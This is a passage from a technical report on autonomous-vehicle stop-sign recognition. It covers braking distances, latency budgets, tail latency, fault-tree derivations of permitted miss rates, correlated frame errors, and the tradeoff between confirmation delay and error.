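| 30 km/h | 12 m | 5.8 s |
| 40 km/h | 21 m | 3.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 32 m | 2.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 0.8 s |
| 70 km/h | 63 m | None |

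Going from 50 to 60 km/h cuts the time available to recognise a sign by more than half, because the car needs more room to brake and covers the remaining distance faster.

The figure of 3 m/s² is a judgement about how hard a car should brake in ordinary driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) rates a self-driving car's stop at traffic lights as normal if it needs less than 3.0 m/s², assertive from 3.0 to 4.5, and aggressive above that. Braking at 4.5 m/s², the car travelling at 50 km/h would have 2.8 seconds to recognise the sign. At 1.5 m/s², it would need 64 m to stop, which would leave no time for recognition.

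The readable range of 60 m is also an assumption. A sign 10 pixels wide at 200 m, as in Lazar and colleagues' example, is about 33 pixels wide at 60 m. That is probably enough to read it on a clear day, but fog, darkness or a parked van can shorten the range considerably.

Recognition delay has to be measured from when the sign becomes readable, even if the software detects it later. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) points out that a model that detects an obstacle late leaves less time to act, however quickly it processes each image. In the stop-sign test of 2023, the detector YOLOv5 found an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 m. If a car at 50 km/h first detects the sign at 40 m instead of 60 m, it has already used 1.4 of its 2.0 seconds. A slower model that can read signs from further away may therefore be the better choice.

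### Where the time goes

Engineers divide the total among the stages between the camera and the brakes. The times below come from different vehicles, so their sum is only an illustration:

| Part of the delay | What has happened by the end of it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The camera has taken an image and sent it to the computer | 0.14 s |
| Processing | The software has a first reading of the sign | 0.40 s |
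| Confirmation | Enough later frames agree with that reading | 0.30 s |
| Planning | The planner has produced a path that ends at the stop line | 0.12 s |
| Brake response | The car is slowing down at the planned rate | 0.27 s |
| Total | | 1.23 s |

The exposure and brake figures draw on *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), a study of a remotely driven car. The exposure figure adds the average wait for the next frame at 30 frames per second to the study's figure of about 120 ms for the camera. The brake figure of 0.27 seconds is the study's estimate for steering, which could not be measured directly. Brakes may respond faster or slower.

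Processing and planning times come from *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025), which measured them on a full-size vehicle running Autoware. The software took 522 ms on average to get from sensor data to a driving decision. About 370 ms of that was spent passing data between programs, a delay that would not show up in a test of the recognition model alone. These times cover the vehicle's general perception of its surroundings, so a dedicated sign reader might be quicker.

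The confirmation time is based on *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026), which describes a sign reader built for a small, low-power computer. The reader keeps the last five readings of each sign and assigns a final label once enough of them agree with sufficient confidence. The computer processes 13.25 frames per second when it searches every frame, so the fifth reading comes 0.30 seconds after the first.

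At 50 km/h the total of 1.23 seconds leaves 0.77 seconds to spare. At 60 km/h it is 0.4 seconds too long, and a car braking at the planned rate would stop nearly 7 m beyond the line. The confirmation rule alone can decide the outcome. The roadworks reader of Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues follows a sign for at least 15 frames, or about a second. With that rule, the total would rise to 1.93 seconds, which is barely acceptable at 50 km/h. (Using fewer frames would save time but let more errors through.)

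Some signs take longer to read because of how they display their message. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues tried to read electronic message boards, whose lamps flicker too fast for a person to notice. The camera records each image line by line, so it often caught only part of the text. They tried combining two or three consecutive images, but the car's movement distorted the text when the images were further apart.

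In real projects, engineers first set the total time allowed between seeing and acting, then divide it among the stages. Strobel, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing*, simulated an emergency stop from 25 m/s for a driverless race car and found that the car could take up to 350 ms to act on a track marker after seeing it. Later stages needed 150 ms, which left 200 ms for perception. The finished system took less than 180 ms, and 28% of that was the wait between frames, which the team says engineers typically overlook.

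A recent production design also has a budget of about 350 ms, but the budget covers different steps. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility whose budget runs from camera exposure to the planner's output and excludes the brakes. The computer took 296 ms on average. The paper does not explain how the company arrived at 350 ms, so readers can't check whether the budget is short enough for the roads where the car will drive.

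The 296 ms doesn't include sign recognition, which runs on a separate chip. Its results join the main chain when they are ready, and the software adjusts them for the time that has passed. This is reasonable if the vehicle can take longer to recognise signs than obstacles. At 50 km/h it usually can, but at 60 km/h only 0.8 seconds are available for a stop sign, and the paper doesn't state the sign reader's delay.

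### When no delay is short enough

At 70 km/h the car needs 63 m to brake, but it can read the sign only from 60 m away, so even instant recognition would be too late. With no delay, the highest speed from which the car could stop in time is √(2 × 3 × 60) = 19.0 m/s, or 68 km/h. The developer therefore has to change something other than the computer's speed.

One option is to read the sign from further away. If all the delays add up to 1.5 seconds, a car at 70 km/h needs a readable range of 92 m. Better cameras help, and lidar can too. Lazar and colleagues found that adding lidar data to the camera image helped most with distant signs that cover few pixels. Lidar measurements show whether a possible sign is at a plausible height and distance, and a sign's reflective surface returns a distinctive signal.

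By the same calculation, a car at 50 km/h needs 32 m just to brake to a stop at 3 m/s², so good results at up to 30 m, such as those in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, can't show that the car will stop in time.

Another option is to limit the car's speed. With a readable range of 60 m and a delay of 1.5 seconds, the highest safe speed is 54 km/h. A developer could restrict the operational design domain to roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h, or have the car slow down when fog shortens its readable range.

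A map can give the car the location of a permanent stop sign long before the camera can read the sign, so the car can start slowing early and use the camera to check the map. For a temporary sign that isn't on the map, the developer can only extend the camera's range, lower the car's speed or have it brake harder. At 70 km/h, braking at 4.5 m/s² would give the car 0.9 seconds to recognise the sign, but regularly braking that hard would increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

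### Stop signs and speed limits

A speed limit often applies from the sign itself, so a car must slow to the new limit by the time it reaches the sign, but it doesn't have to stop. Slowing from v to a lower speed u at a deceleration a takes a distance of (v² − u²)/2a. At 3 m/s², a car going from 50 to 30 km/h needs 21 m. If the sign is readable from 60 m away, that leaves 2.8 seconds for all delays, compared with 2.0 seconds for a stop sign. If the new limit is higher than the old one, there is no braking deadline, and a late reading only keeps the car at the lower speed for longer.

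The two signs differ more in what happens after a missed deadline. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking one second too late, at the planned rate. At the start of a 30 km/h zone, it passes the sign at 44 km/h and reaches 30 km/h about 14 m further on. At a stop sign, it crosses the line at 33 km/h and stops 14 m beyond it, which may be in the path of crossing traffic. To stop at the line, it would have to brake at 5.3 m/s² instead of the planned rate.

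Repeated signs also tend to give a car a second chance to read a speed limit, as they did at roadworks for the sign-recognition system of Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, whereas a stop sign usually appears only once at each junction. A developer could therefore accept a slower confirmation rule for speed limits than for stop signs, especially where the limit rises and a false reading would make the car speed.

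### A test based on stopping distance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used a deadline of this kind in a pass mark for recognition. In its 2026 study, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and the researchers average the confidence scores from five detectors. A pass requires the average to reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, the stopping distance they calculated for a dry road, and to stay at or above that level for the rest of the approach.

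The first set of simulations has 972 scenarios, covering every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 adds worse weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog and a low sun had the worst effects. The researchers say a significant portion of the scenarios went well, but they don't give a pass rate, so it's unclear how often the failures they describe occur.

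In one of those failures, the weather was clear but a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The five detectors' average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 m and passed 0.75 only below 13.55 m. The study allows one second for reaction, in which a car at 30 mph travels 13.4 m. The car would therefore reach the sign at almost full speed, just as it began to brake. Even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it would have to brake at 9.4 m/s² to stop in time, which is more than the study's dry road allows.

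The pass mark is too lenient for ordinary driving. The study calculates the braking distance in metres as s²/(250f), where s is the speed in km/h and f is the friction between tyres and road. With f = 0.75, this means braking at about 7.2 m/s². The paper calls this a comfortable stop, but under the behaviour assessment above, anything over 4.5 m/s² would be aggressive. At 3 m/s², with the same reaction time, the stopping distance from 30 mph is 43 m. A car that recognised the sign at 25.55 m and braked at that rate would cross the line at 37 km/h.

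The study also uses the dry-road distance in its rain scenarios. By its formula, a car on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25 needs 50.7 m, about twice the dry-road distance. In some of the rainy approaches that passed, the sign may therefore have been recognised too late.

In other respects the test is strict, because it requires the average to stay above 0.75. A car whose detectors briefly lose a sign would fail, even though a tracker or sign memory could bridge the gap. The researchers saw such a loss with a real car at 10 mph, when a person stood partly in front of the sign. The average rose above 0.75 at about 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. A car with a working tracker would probably have stopped normally. At 25 mph, the detectors found nothing until the car was within its stopping distance of just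 over 19 m, and the average reached 0.75 only at about 13 m, so a tracker could not have helped. A human drove in both tests, so neither shows how an automated car would have braked.

The five detectors were also trained on general photographs rather than driving scenes, so a carmaker's own detector might do better. The simulator leaves out motion blur, so detection could be worse with a real camera. The method is more useful than the scores because any developer can apply it to their own detector, using a deceleration that suits the road.

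### Why the slowest frames matter most

An average delay describes a typical approach, but a car has to stop at nearly every stop sign. If it meets the deadline on average but misses it on one approach in a hundred, it will run a stop sign every few days in a town where it encounters 20 or 30 a day. Engineers therefore look at the *tail latency*, the delay of the slowest few frames.

An early study of the problem, *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), deals with obstacle avoidance. It divides reaction time into the wait for the next sensor frame, each module's computing time, and the time data spends waiting for a busy or scheduled module. In Baidu's Apollo, computing and waiting together took 74 ms on average and 203 ms in the worst case.

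To find out whether that difference mattered, the team delayed the car's commands in simulation until it crashed. A car following another at 35 km/h, 10 m behind, could tolerate a delay of 411 ms when the leader braked suddenly. A car at 25 km/h could tolerate only 160 ms if something emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 m ahead. Apollo's average delay would have been short enough in both cases, but its worst delay would have caused a crash in the second.

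The delays were longest in heavy traffic, when the car had least time to spare, because more road users meant more work for the software. Planning took up to 1.8 times as long. The team changed the software to deal with the most urgent objects first and to do some calculations in advance. This cut the worst delay to 124 ms and prevented about 93% of the crashes that the original Apollo had in 329 difficult simulated scenarios. With Autoware, the reduction was 61%.

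Sign readers are similarly slowed by the number of signs in view. Mishra and colleagues found that their system needs about 20 ms more for every sign it classifies. At a junction with ten signs, classification alone takes about 0.2 seconds per frame, so reading them all five times takes about a second. Other programs can also slow the sign reader down. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) examined several networks sharing one computer and found that the delay in combining their results varied much more than the running time of any single network would suggest.

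Measurements from whole vehicles are still scarce, and they need careful reading. He and Shi report these totals for Autoware, from sensor data to driving decision:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Average | 522 ms |
| 95th percentile | 789 ms |
| 99th percentile | 1,037 ms |
| Maximum | 1,418 ms |

Each total is the sum of the corresponding figures for the four stages. Adding them is correct for averages but not for percentiles, because the slowest 1% of planning runs need not follow the slowest 1% of perception runs. The true 99th percentile is therefore probably lower than 1,037 ms. The maximum is best read as an upper bound on what the team observed, but it still suits a cautious budget because heavy traffic can slow several stages at once. Replacing 0.52 seconds with 1.42 in the budget above raises the total from 1.23 to 2.13 seconds, and the car misses its deadline at 50 km/h.

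Saito and colleagues found much less variation, with a standard deviation of 15 ms around an average of 296 ms. But they measured in controlled conditions with the vehicle stationary, and they did not establish a worst case. They say dense traffic could increase the variation.

Engineers can also miss slow responses if they start the clock too late or stop it too early. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested six driving models on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. Some models met the deadline if the team counted only the network's median running time. When the team measured from camera exposure to finished plan, ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 ms at the 95th percentile, and DriveVA was late with every plan. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a test with a model car, the worst delays came from the Wi-Fi link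 that carried commands to the motor, which took 3.4 ms at the median but 65.6 ms at the 95th percentile. A full-size car would normally use cables instead, but the test illustrates why engineers have to time the whole chain.

The industry has begun to measure the longest delays directly. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car computers, ranks them by the delay that 99.9% of runs stay within. Its developers chose that level partly because a stricter one would have needed weeks of testing instead of about a day. A computer that processes ten frames per second will exceed that delay about once every 100 seconds. Most of those slow frames do no harm because no sign depends on them. If they occurred at random, the frame that confirms a stop sign would be slow on about one approach in 1,000. Where traffic causes the delays, the share would be higher at busy junctions. Whether that is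 acceptable depends on the permitted rate of missed signs, because a reading that comes too late has the same effect as a miss.

### Calculating the deadline from the scene

A fixed limit such as 350 ms has to cover the most urgent situation the car will face, so it is stricter than necessary most of the time. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much delay the car can tolerate at each moment. Like COLA, it deals with obstacles such as other vehicles.

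For each nearby vehicle, Zhuyi starts with a long delay, such as one second. It calculates how far the car would travel during its reaction time and then while braking hard, at 4.9 m/s² or more. It checks that this distance is less than the gap to the other vehicle's future position, reduced by 10% for safety, and that the car will have slowed to below the other vehicle's speed. If no moment it tries passes both checks, it shortens the delay by 33 ms and starts again. The longest delay that passes is the tolerable one. Each camera has to meet the shortest tolerable delay among the vehicles it can see.

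In one simulated scenario, a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle. The front camera had to deliver a result within 167 ms, or six times per second, while the side cameras could take 500 ms or more. Across nine scenarios, the car never needed more than 36% of the frames that three cameras would supply at 30 frames per second. At some combinations of speed and distance, no frame rate could prevent a crash, just as no recognition delay is short enough for the car to stop in time at 70 km/h in the stop-sign example.

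Zhuyi also assumes that the software needs five frames to confirm a new object, so any increase in the processing time per frame delays recognition by several times as much. The same applies to a stop sign. If processing one frame takes *l* seconds and the car then needs five more frames at the same rate, recognition takes 6*l* seconds. Even if the whole 2.0 seconds at 50 km/h were available for recognition, each frame could take no more than 0.33 seconds.

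For signs, this approach works better during development than on the road. A developer who replays a recorded drive knows where every sign was and can calculate each deadline. A moving car can calculate deadlines only for objects it has already detected, so it can't calculate one for a stop sign it hasn't recognised unless the map contains the sign. Hsiao and colleagues list undetected objects as a subject for future work.

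*Dual Stress* (2026) uses a related calculation to judge collision warnings. It divides the deceleration needed to avoid a collision by the most the brakes can provide. Once the result exceeds 1, braking alone can't prevent the collision. A warning counts as useful only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before that point. For a stop sign, the required deceleration is v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is the remaining distance. A car at 50 km/h with brakes capable of 7 m/s² needs at least 13.8 m to stop, but a normal stop should begin 32 m before the line. If a developer sets the recognition deadline by the brakes' limit, a car that recognises the sign at the deadline will have to make an emergency stop.

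### One model for signs and steering

A modular system can set a separate deadline for recognising signs, but an end-to-end model produces steering and speed together, so the whole model must meet the deadline of its most urgent task. In simulation, that deadline is far shorter than two seconds. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed a model's commands and recorded a driving score of 75.6 at 100 ms, 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at one second. The model also made decisions less often as the delay grew, which accounts for part of the drop. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) found a sharper drop, with its models completing at least 91% of routes at added delays of up to 100 ms but at most 8% at 200 ms.

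General-purpose AI models are much slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several of them drove a real Toyota Corolla by issuing motion commands while the car kept moving. The fastest, Astra, took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a command, and Fable took 22.2. A car at 50 km/h travels 68 m in 4.9 seconds, so if a stop sign became readable at 60 m, the car would pass it before the model responded. With that delay and braking at 3 m/s², the car could stop in time only at speeds up to about 33 km/h. Half of Astra's commands took longer than the median and would require a lower speed.

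## From a safety target to a permitted error rate

No recognition software reads every sign in time, so a developer has to decide how many signs the software may miss. To set this limit, engineers usually start with the highest acceptable rate of accidents, divide it among the possible causes, and convert the share for missed signs into an error rate per sign and then per frame.

### Dividing the target among causes

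The usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, the engineer adds their probabilities (a close approximation when they are small). If two failures must happen together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. For example, a car may run a stop sign because the detector misses it or because the planner fails to respond to it, so the engineer adds those probabilities. If the car also has a map of stop signs, a missed detection matters only when the map lacks the sign too, so the engineer multiplies the probabilities of those two failures.

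*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes the accident target as a "risk budget" that developers allocate to different hazards, keeping a share for hazards that nobody has identified. A US list of crash types covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so that share could be set at the remaining 0.6%. Using that figure assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as cars driven by humans.

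Developers have to choose how to split the risk budget, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A developer who gives missed signs 10% of the budget instead of 1% can accept ten times as many misses, but has to make other parts of the car safer.

### A worked example from aviation

The clearest published derivation of a permitted error rate for a learned sign detector concerns aircraft taxiing past no-entry signs, not cars. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that uses a camera to detect these signs and warns the pilot when the aircraft approaches a restricted part of the airport. The system and its error budget come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

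The pilot is still the main safeguard, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allots a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the software failing to confirm a sign. An average flight involves two signs that the software must confirm, so the target is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. Pai states this target per taxi operation, but it makes most sense as a limit for each sign, because the halving already accounts for the second sign.

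The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the detector has to find signs from up to 85 m away. The aircraft travels 46 m while the pilot reacts and 20 m while braking, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for recognition. The software has 12 frames in that time to recognize a sign, or about ten per second.

The software confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of the 12 frames, in any order. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the per-frame miss rate and each frame is independent of the others, the probability of failure is

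Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* frames are misses. There are 792 ways to miss exactly seven.

| Per-frame miss rate | Chance that the software fails to confirm a sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 (the target) |
| 20% | 1 in 260 |

The miss rate can therefore be at most 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and a mediocre detector would meet it. At that rate, the failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

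The permitted miss rate depends on the formula used. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead of Pai's formula, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a sign confirmed at five detections. By Pai's formula, that combination would fail on 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the target.

### How many test images the limit requires

A test gives only an estimate of the true miss rate. To find out how many images are enough, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over independent samples is far from the true value. The number of samples has to be at least

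ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true rates, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. The answer is 26,393 images. If the detector misses no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, and so within the limit.

The inequality is cautious because it holds for any distribution of errors, and Pai notes that other methods could need fewer images. But it requires independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Frames from one approach are not independent, because they show the same sign in much the same light. If a developer collected 26,393 frames from only 2,200 approaches, about 12 per approach, and the detector either found or missed the sign in every frame of an approach, those frames would count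 as only 2,200 samples. The margin ε would then grow to 0.042, and the true miss rate could be 14%, which is over the limit, when the measured rate was 10%.

### When one fault affects every frame

Correlation between frames causes a far larger error in the binomial formula's result. If a detector misses the same tenth of signs in every frame and always finds the rest, its average per-frame miss rate is the required 10%. But it fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is about 2,000 times the calculated 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 500 times the target.

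Most detectors will fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, mention a model for dependent errors called the beta-binomial. Applied to signs, it gives each sign its own miss rate, scattered around the average. The correlation between frames is 0 if every sign is equally hard to detect, and 1 if the detector misses each sign either always or never. With Pai's 12 frames, six detections and average miss rate of 10%, the model gives these results:

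| Correlation between frames | Signs not confirmed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | One quarter |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | Just under |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 360 times |
| 1 | 10% | 500 times |

A correlation of only 0.01 uses up nearly all of Pai's margin. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), which covers errors shared between separate perception systems, says such low correlations are rare and a developer would need test data to demonstrate one. Frames from a single camera are likely to have more in common than separate systems do.

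Measurements on traffic signs also suggest that errors in successive images are not independent. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used image sequences from the German benchmark that show signs as a car approaches them. They added realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other flaws, most of which stayed the same throughout a sequence. Their classifier misclassified the sign in 7.89% of images. The most common answer over ten images was still wrong 3.69% of the time. If the errors had been independent, it would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time.

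Nearly half of the per-frame error rate therefore remained after the vote. In the table above, 8% remains at a correlation of 0.1 and 73% at 0.5, so the correlation between the classifier's errors in different frames was probably between those values. The comparison is rough because the study measured wrong classes rather than misses and because the researchers added the weather themselves, though real rain also lasts for the whole approach to a sign.

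An average miss rate may be the wrong quantity to limit. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle in a larger share of frames prevented more collisions, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. For signs, a developer could instead limit how often the detector misses one for the entire time the car has to read it.

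### Specifying a limit and verifying it

Pai acknowledges that successive frames are not independent, but says the assumption of independence is used to specify the requirements, not to verify them. Engineers would have to test the finished software on realistic sequences of correlated frames. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and constant failure, so software that meets the requirements will meet the target even if its errors are systematic.

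Pai's requirements include the safety target, which engineers can test on whole approaches without assuming anything about single frames. By the formula that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448, about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure would support a failure rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The 10% per-frame error limit then serves as a design goal, and it does no harm if it turns out to be too lenient.

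But a detector can meet the per-frame limit without meeting the target, as the one that always misses the same tenth of signs shows. Pai also requires that misses make up no more than 18.7% of the 12 frames. This rule can hardly apply to each approach separately, because even a detector with independent errors and a 10% miss rate would break it on 11% of approaches, so it probably doesn't exclude the detector that always misses the same signs. A supplier could therefore deliver a detector that meets its 10% specification, and the aircraft could still pass far too many signs without a warning.

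Pai's calculation also leaves out phantom signs and wrong classes. It assumes that nothing else in view resembles a no-entry sign, the only kind of sign the detector has to find. Pai says this makes the requirements too optimistic, and proposes a model with more than two outcomes per frame. The omission would matter more on a road, which has many kinds of sign. There, phantom signs and harmful confusions would each need their own branch of the fault tree.

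### A derivation for a road vehicle

Salay and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Their detector used lidar at ten frames per second. They calculated that the car could crash if it stopped braking for about half a second, or five frames. The tracker loses an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 misses out of at most 55 frames.

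The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the team raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The crowded rate rose more because the team had only 67 crowded frames. With the raised rates, the binomial formula puts the chance of at least 14 misses at 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of driving in the data but contribute nearly 90% of the calculated risk. At the measured rate of 4.5%, the chance in crowded scenes would have been about 10⁻⁷. The calculated risk came mainly from the shortage of data rather than poor detection, so collecting more crowded frames would be the easiest way to reduce it.

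The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so this bound is equivalent to one crash every 126 hours. The bound is deliberately cautious, and the real rate could be much lower, but the conversion shows why a permitted error rate needs a unit, such as per frame or per hour.

This calculation also treats frames as independent. Salay and colleagues consider that appropriate for typical cars, but say that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, so they suggest a separate formula for unusual cars. A developer could do the same for faded or backlit signs, so that a good average would no longer hide a group of signs that the detector always misses.

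### A stop sign on the road

The same method can give a limit for a driverless car at stop signs. The starting point here is one severe accident per 100,000 hours of driving, which Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, use as a benchmark for human drivers. All the other inputs are illustrative:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
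|---|---|
| Severe accidents allowed from all causes | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Share of these allowed for missed stop signs | 1%, or 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Stop signs on the car's route | 10 per hour |
| Chance that another vehicle is crossing | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that neither vehicle avoids the collision | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that the collision is severe | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying the last three values gives a one in 1,000 chance that a missed sign leads to a severe accident. The car passes ten signs an hour, so the permitted miss rate is 10⁻⁷ / (10 × 0.001) = 10⁻⁵, or one sign in 100,000. Betschinske and colleagues set out an example from ISO 21448 that uses the same approach. It divides the accepted rate of harm by the probabilities of exposure, loss of control and severe injury to get the accepted rate of the dangerous behaviour.

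The limit tightens to one sign in 500,000 if another vehicle is crossing on one approach in four, and loosens to one in 10,000 if that happens on one approach in 200.

Converting the limit of one in 100,000 to a rate per frame again depends on the correlation between frames. With Pai's confirmation rule and independent frames, the detector is allowed to miss the sign in 7.8% of frames. The limit per sign is 20 times stricter than the aircraft's, but the per-frame rate is not much stricter than the aircraft's 12.4%, because the software fails only after seven misses. If the detector misses a given sign either in every frame or in none, the permitted miss rate falls to 0.001%, so a per-frame limit indicates almost nothing about safety unless the correlation is known.

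Cameras alone are unlikely to meet such a limit soon. Lazar and colleagues' pipeline failed to detect 0.49% of signs of all kinds, 490 times the limit in this example. Adding a map would help. If the map lacks two stop signs in 100 and its gaps are independent of the camera's misses, the two together would meet the limit even if the camera missed one sign in 2,000. But with a correlation of just 0.01 between the gaps and the misses, both would fail on about four signs in 100,000, four times the limit. Some correlation is likely, because a temporary stop sign at roadworks may be both missing from the map and harder to recognise.

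*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) raises objections to the ISO 21448 example that also apply here. One is that each probability should take account of everything earlier in the chain. A car that has missed a stop sign may enter the junction at full speed, so the one-in-ten chance of a severe collision would be too low if it were based on ordinary junction crashes, in which many drivers had slowed down. Another is that the formula covers only one dangerous behaviour, though several can cause the same harm. If the 1% share must also cover late readings and stop signs read as something else, less of it is left for misses.

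The remaining objection is that exposure depends on the car itself. A route planner that avoids main roads may send the car past more stop signs, or past ones on quieter roads. An update to the route planner could change the permitted miss rate even if the recognition software stayed the same.

### When a part may fail more often than the car

The example allows one missed sign in 100,000, or one every 10,000 hours at ten signs an hour. That is ten times the rate of severe accidents allowed from all causes, and 1,000 times the rate allowed from missed stop signs. The miss rate can be this much higher because most misses don't lead to an accident.

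Popov and colleagues, from City, University of London and Intel, built a model of this effect. In the model, the car moves between normal and hazardous conditions, and a perception failure causes an accident only if it happens during a hazard. They estimated how often hazards occur from drone recordings of German motorways, counting as a hazard any moment when vehicles could collide within five seconds under certain assumptions about braking and acceleration. At 100 to 130 km/h, the average gap between hazards was about 18 seconds, and each hazard lasted about four seconds.

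That amounts to some 160 hazards an hour. If the perception system misses one in 10,000, it fails dangerously once every 62 hours on average, which is 1,600 times the benchmark rate for severe accidents of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Yet the modelled chance of an accident over 9,100 hours of driving is just under 2%, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, well below the benchmark.

Most of this allowance comes from the assumption that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident only about once in 10,000 times. The team had no suitable data for this and tried a range of plausible values. They attribute the allowance to non-hazardous traffic, which masks failures, but by their own figures hazards are present nearly a fifth of the time, so this accounts for a factor of only about five. A car that overlooks a hazard on a motorway for a second will often avoid an accident, but one that misses a stop sign may have no later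 chance to correct the error. In the example above, a missed stop sign leads to a severe accident once in 1,000 times, ten times the rate assumed for an overlooked hazard.

A part that has to work in every hazard has no such allowance. If the car perceives every hazard correctly but responds wrongly to one in a million, the modeled chance of an accident over 9,100 hours exceeds 80%, about 18 times the benchmark rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) also found that failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, mattered most. But that result relies partly on the assumption that no accident can happen before the car notices a hazard it had overlooked, which is unrealistic for a missed stop sign.

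A developer can also mistakenly apply the allowance for uneventful driving twice. A miss rate per sign already excludes the long stretches of road without signs, and the one-in-20 chance of crossing traffic already accounts for empty junctions. Relaxing the limit again for uneventful driving would permit too many misses.

Finally, the calculation assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous moments than in safe ones. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a hazardous environment may be especially hard for perception. If the car is five times as likely to miss a stop sign when another vehicle is crossing, the permitted average miss rate falls from one sign in 100,000 to about one in 420,000. The developer can avoid estimating this effect by applying the original limit only to approaches with crossing traffic, as in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. But with traffic crossing on one approach in 20, the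 test drivers would need 20 times as many approaches to collect the same evidence.

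## The trade between waiting longer and erring more

A car that waits for more frames before accepting a sign usually makes fewer mistakes, but it keeps moving while it waits. At 50 km/h, every tenth of a second of waiting uses up 1.4 m of the distance left for braking. A limit on delay therefore restricts how low the limit on error can be set, and vice versa.

### One detection or six

Suppose that the software gets 12 frames, at ten per second, before the car has to start braking for a stop sign. The detector misses a real sign in 10% of frames and reports a phantom in 5% of frames where there is no sign. Errors in different frames are independent. The results depend on how many detections the car requires before it acts:

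| Detections required | Chance of accepting a phantom | Chance of missing a real sign | Shortest wait | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1 in a trillion | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 3 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 180 million | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
| 6 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.6 s | 8.3 m |
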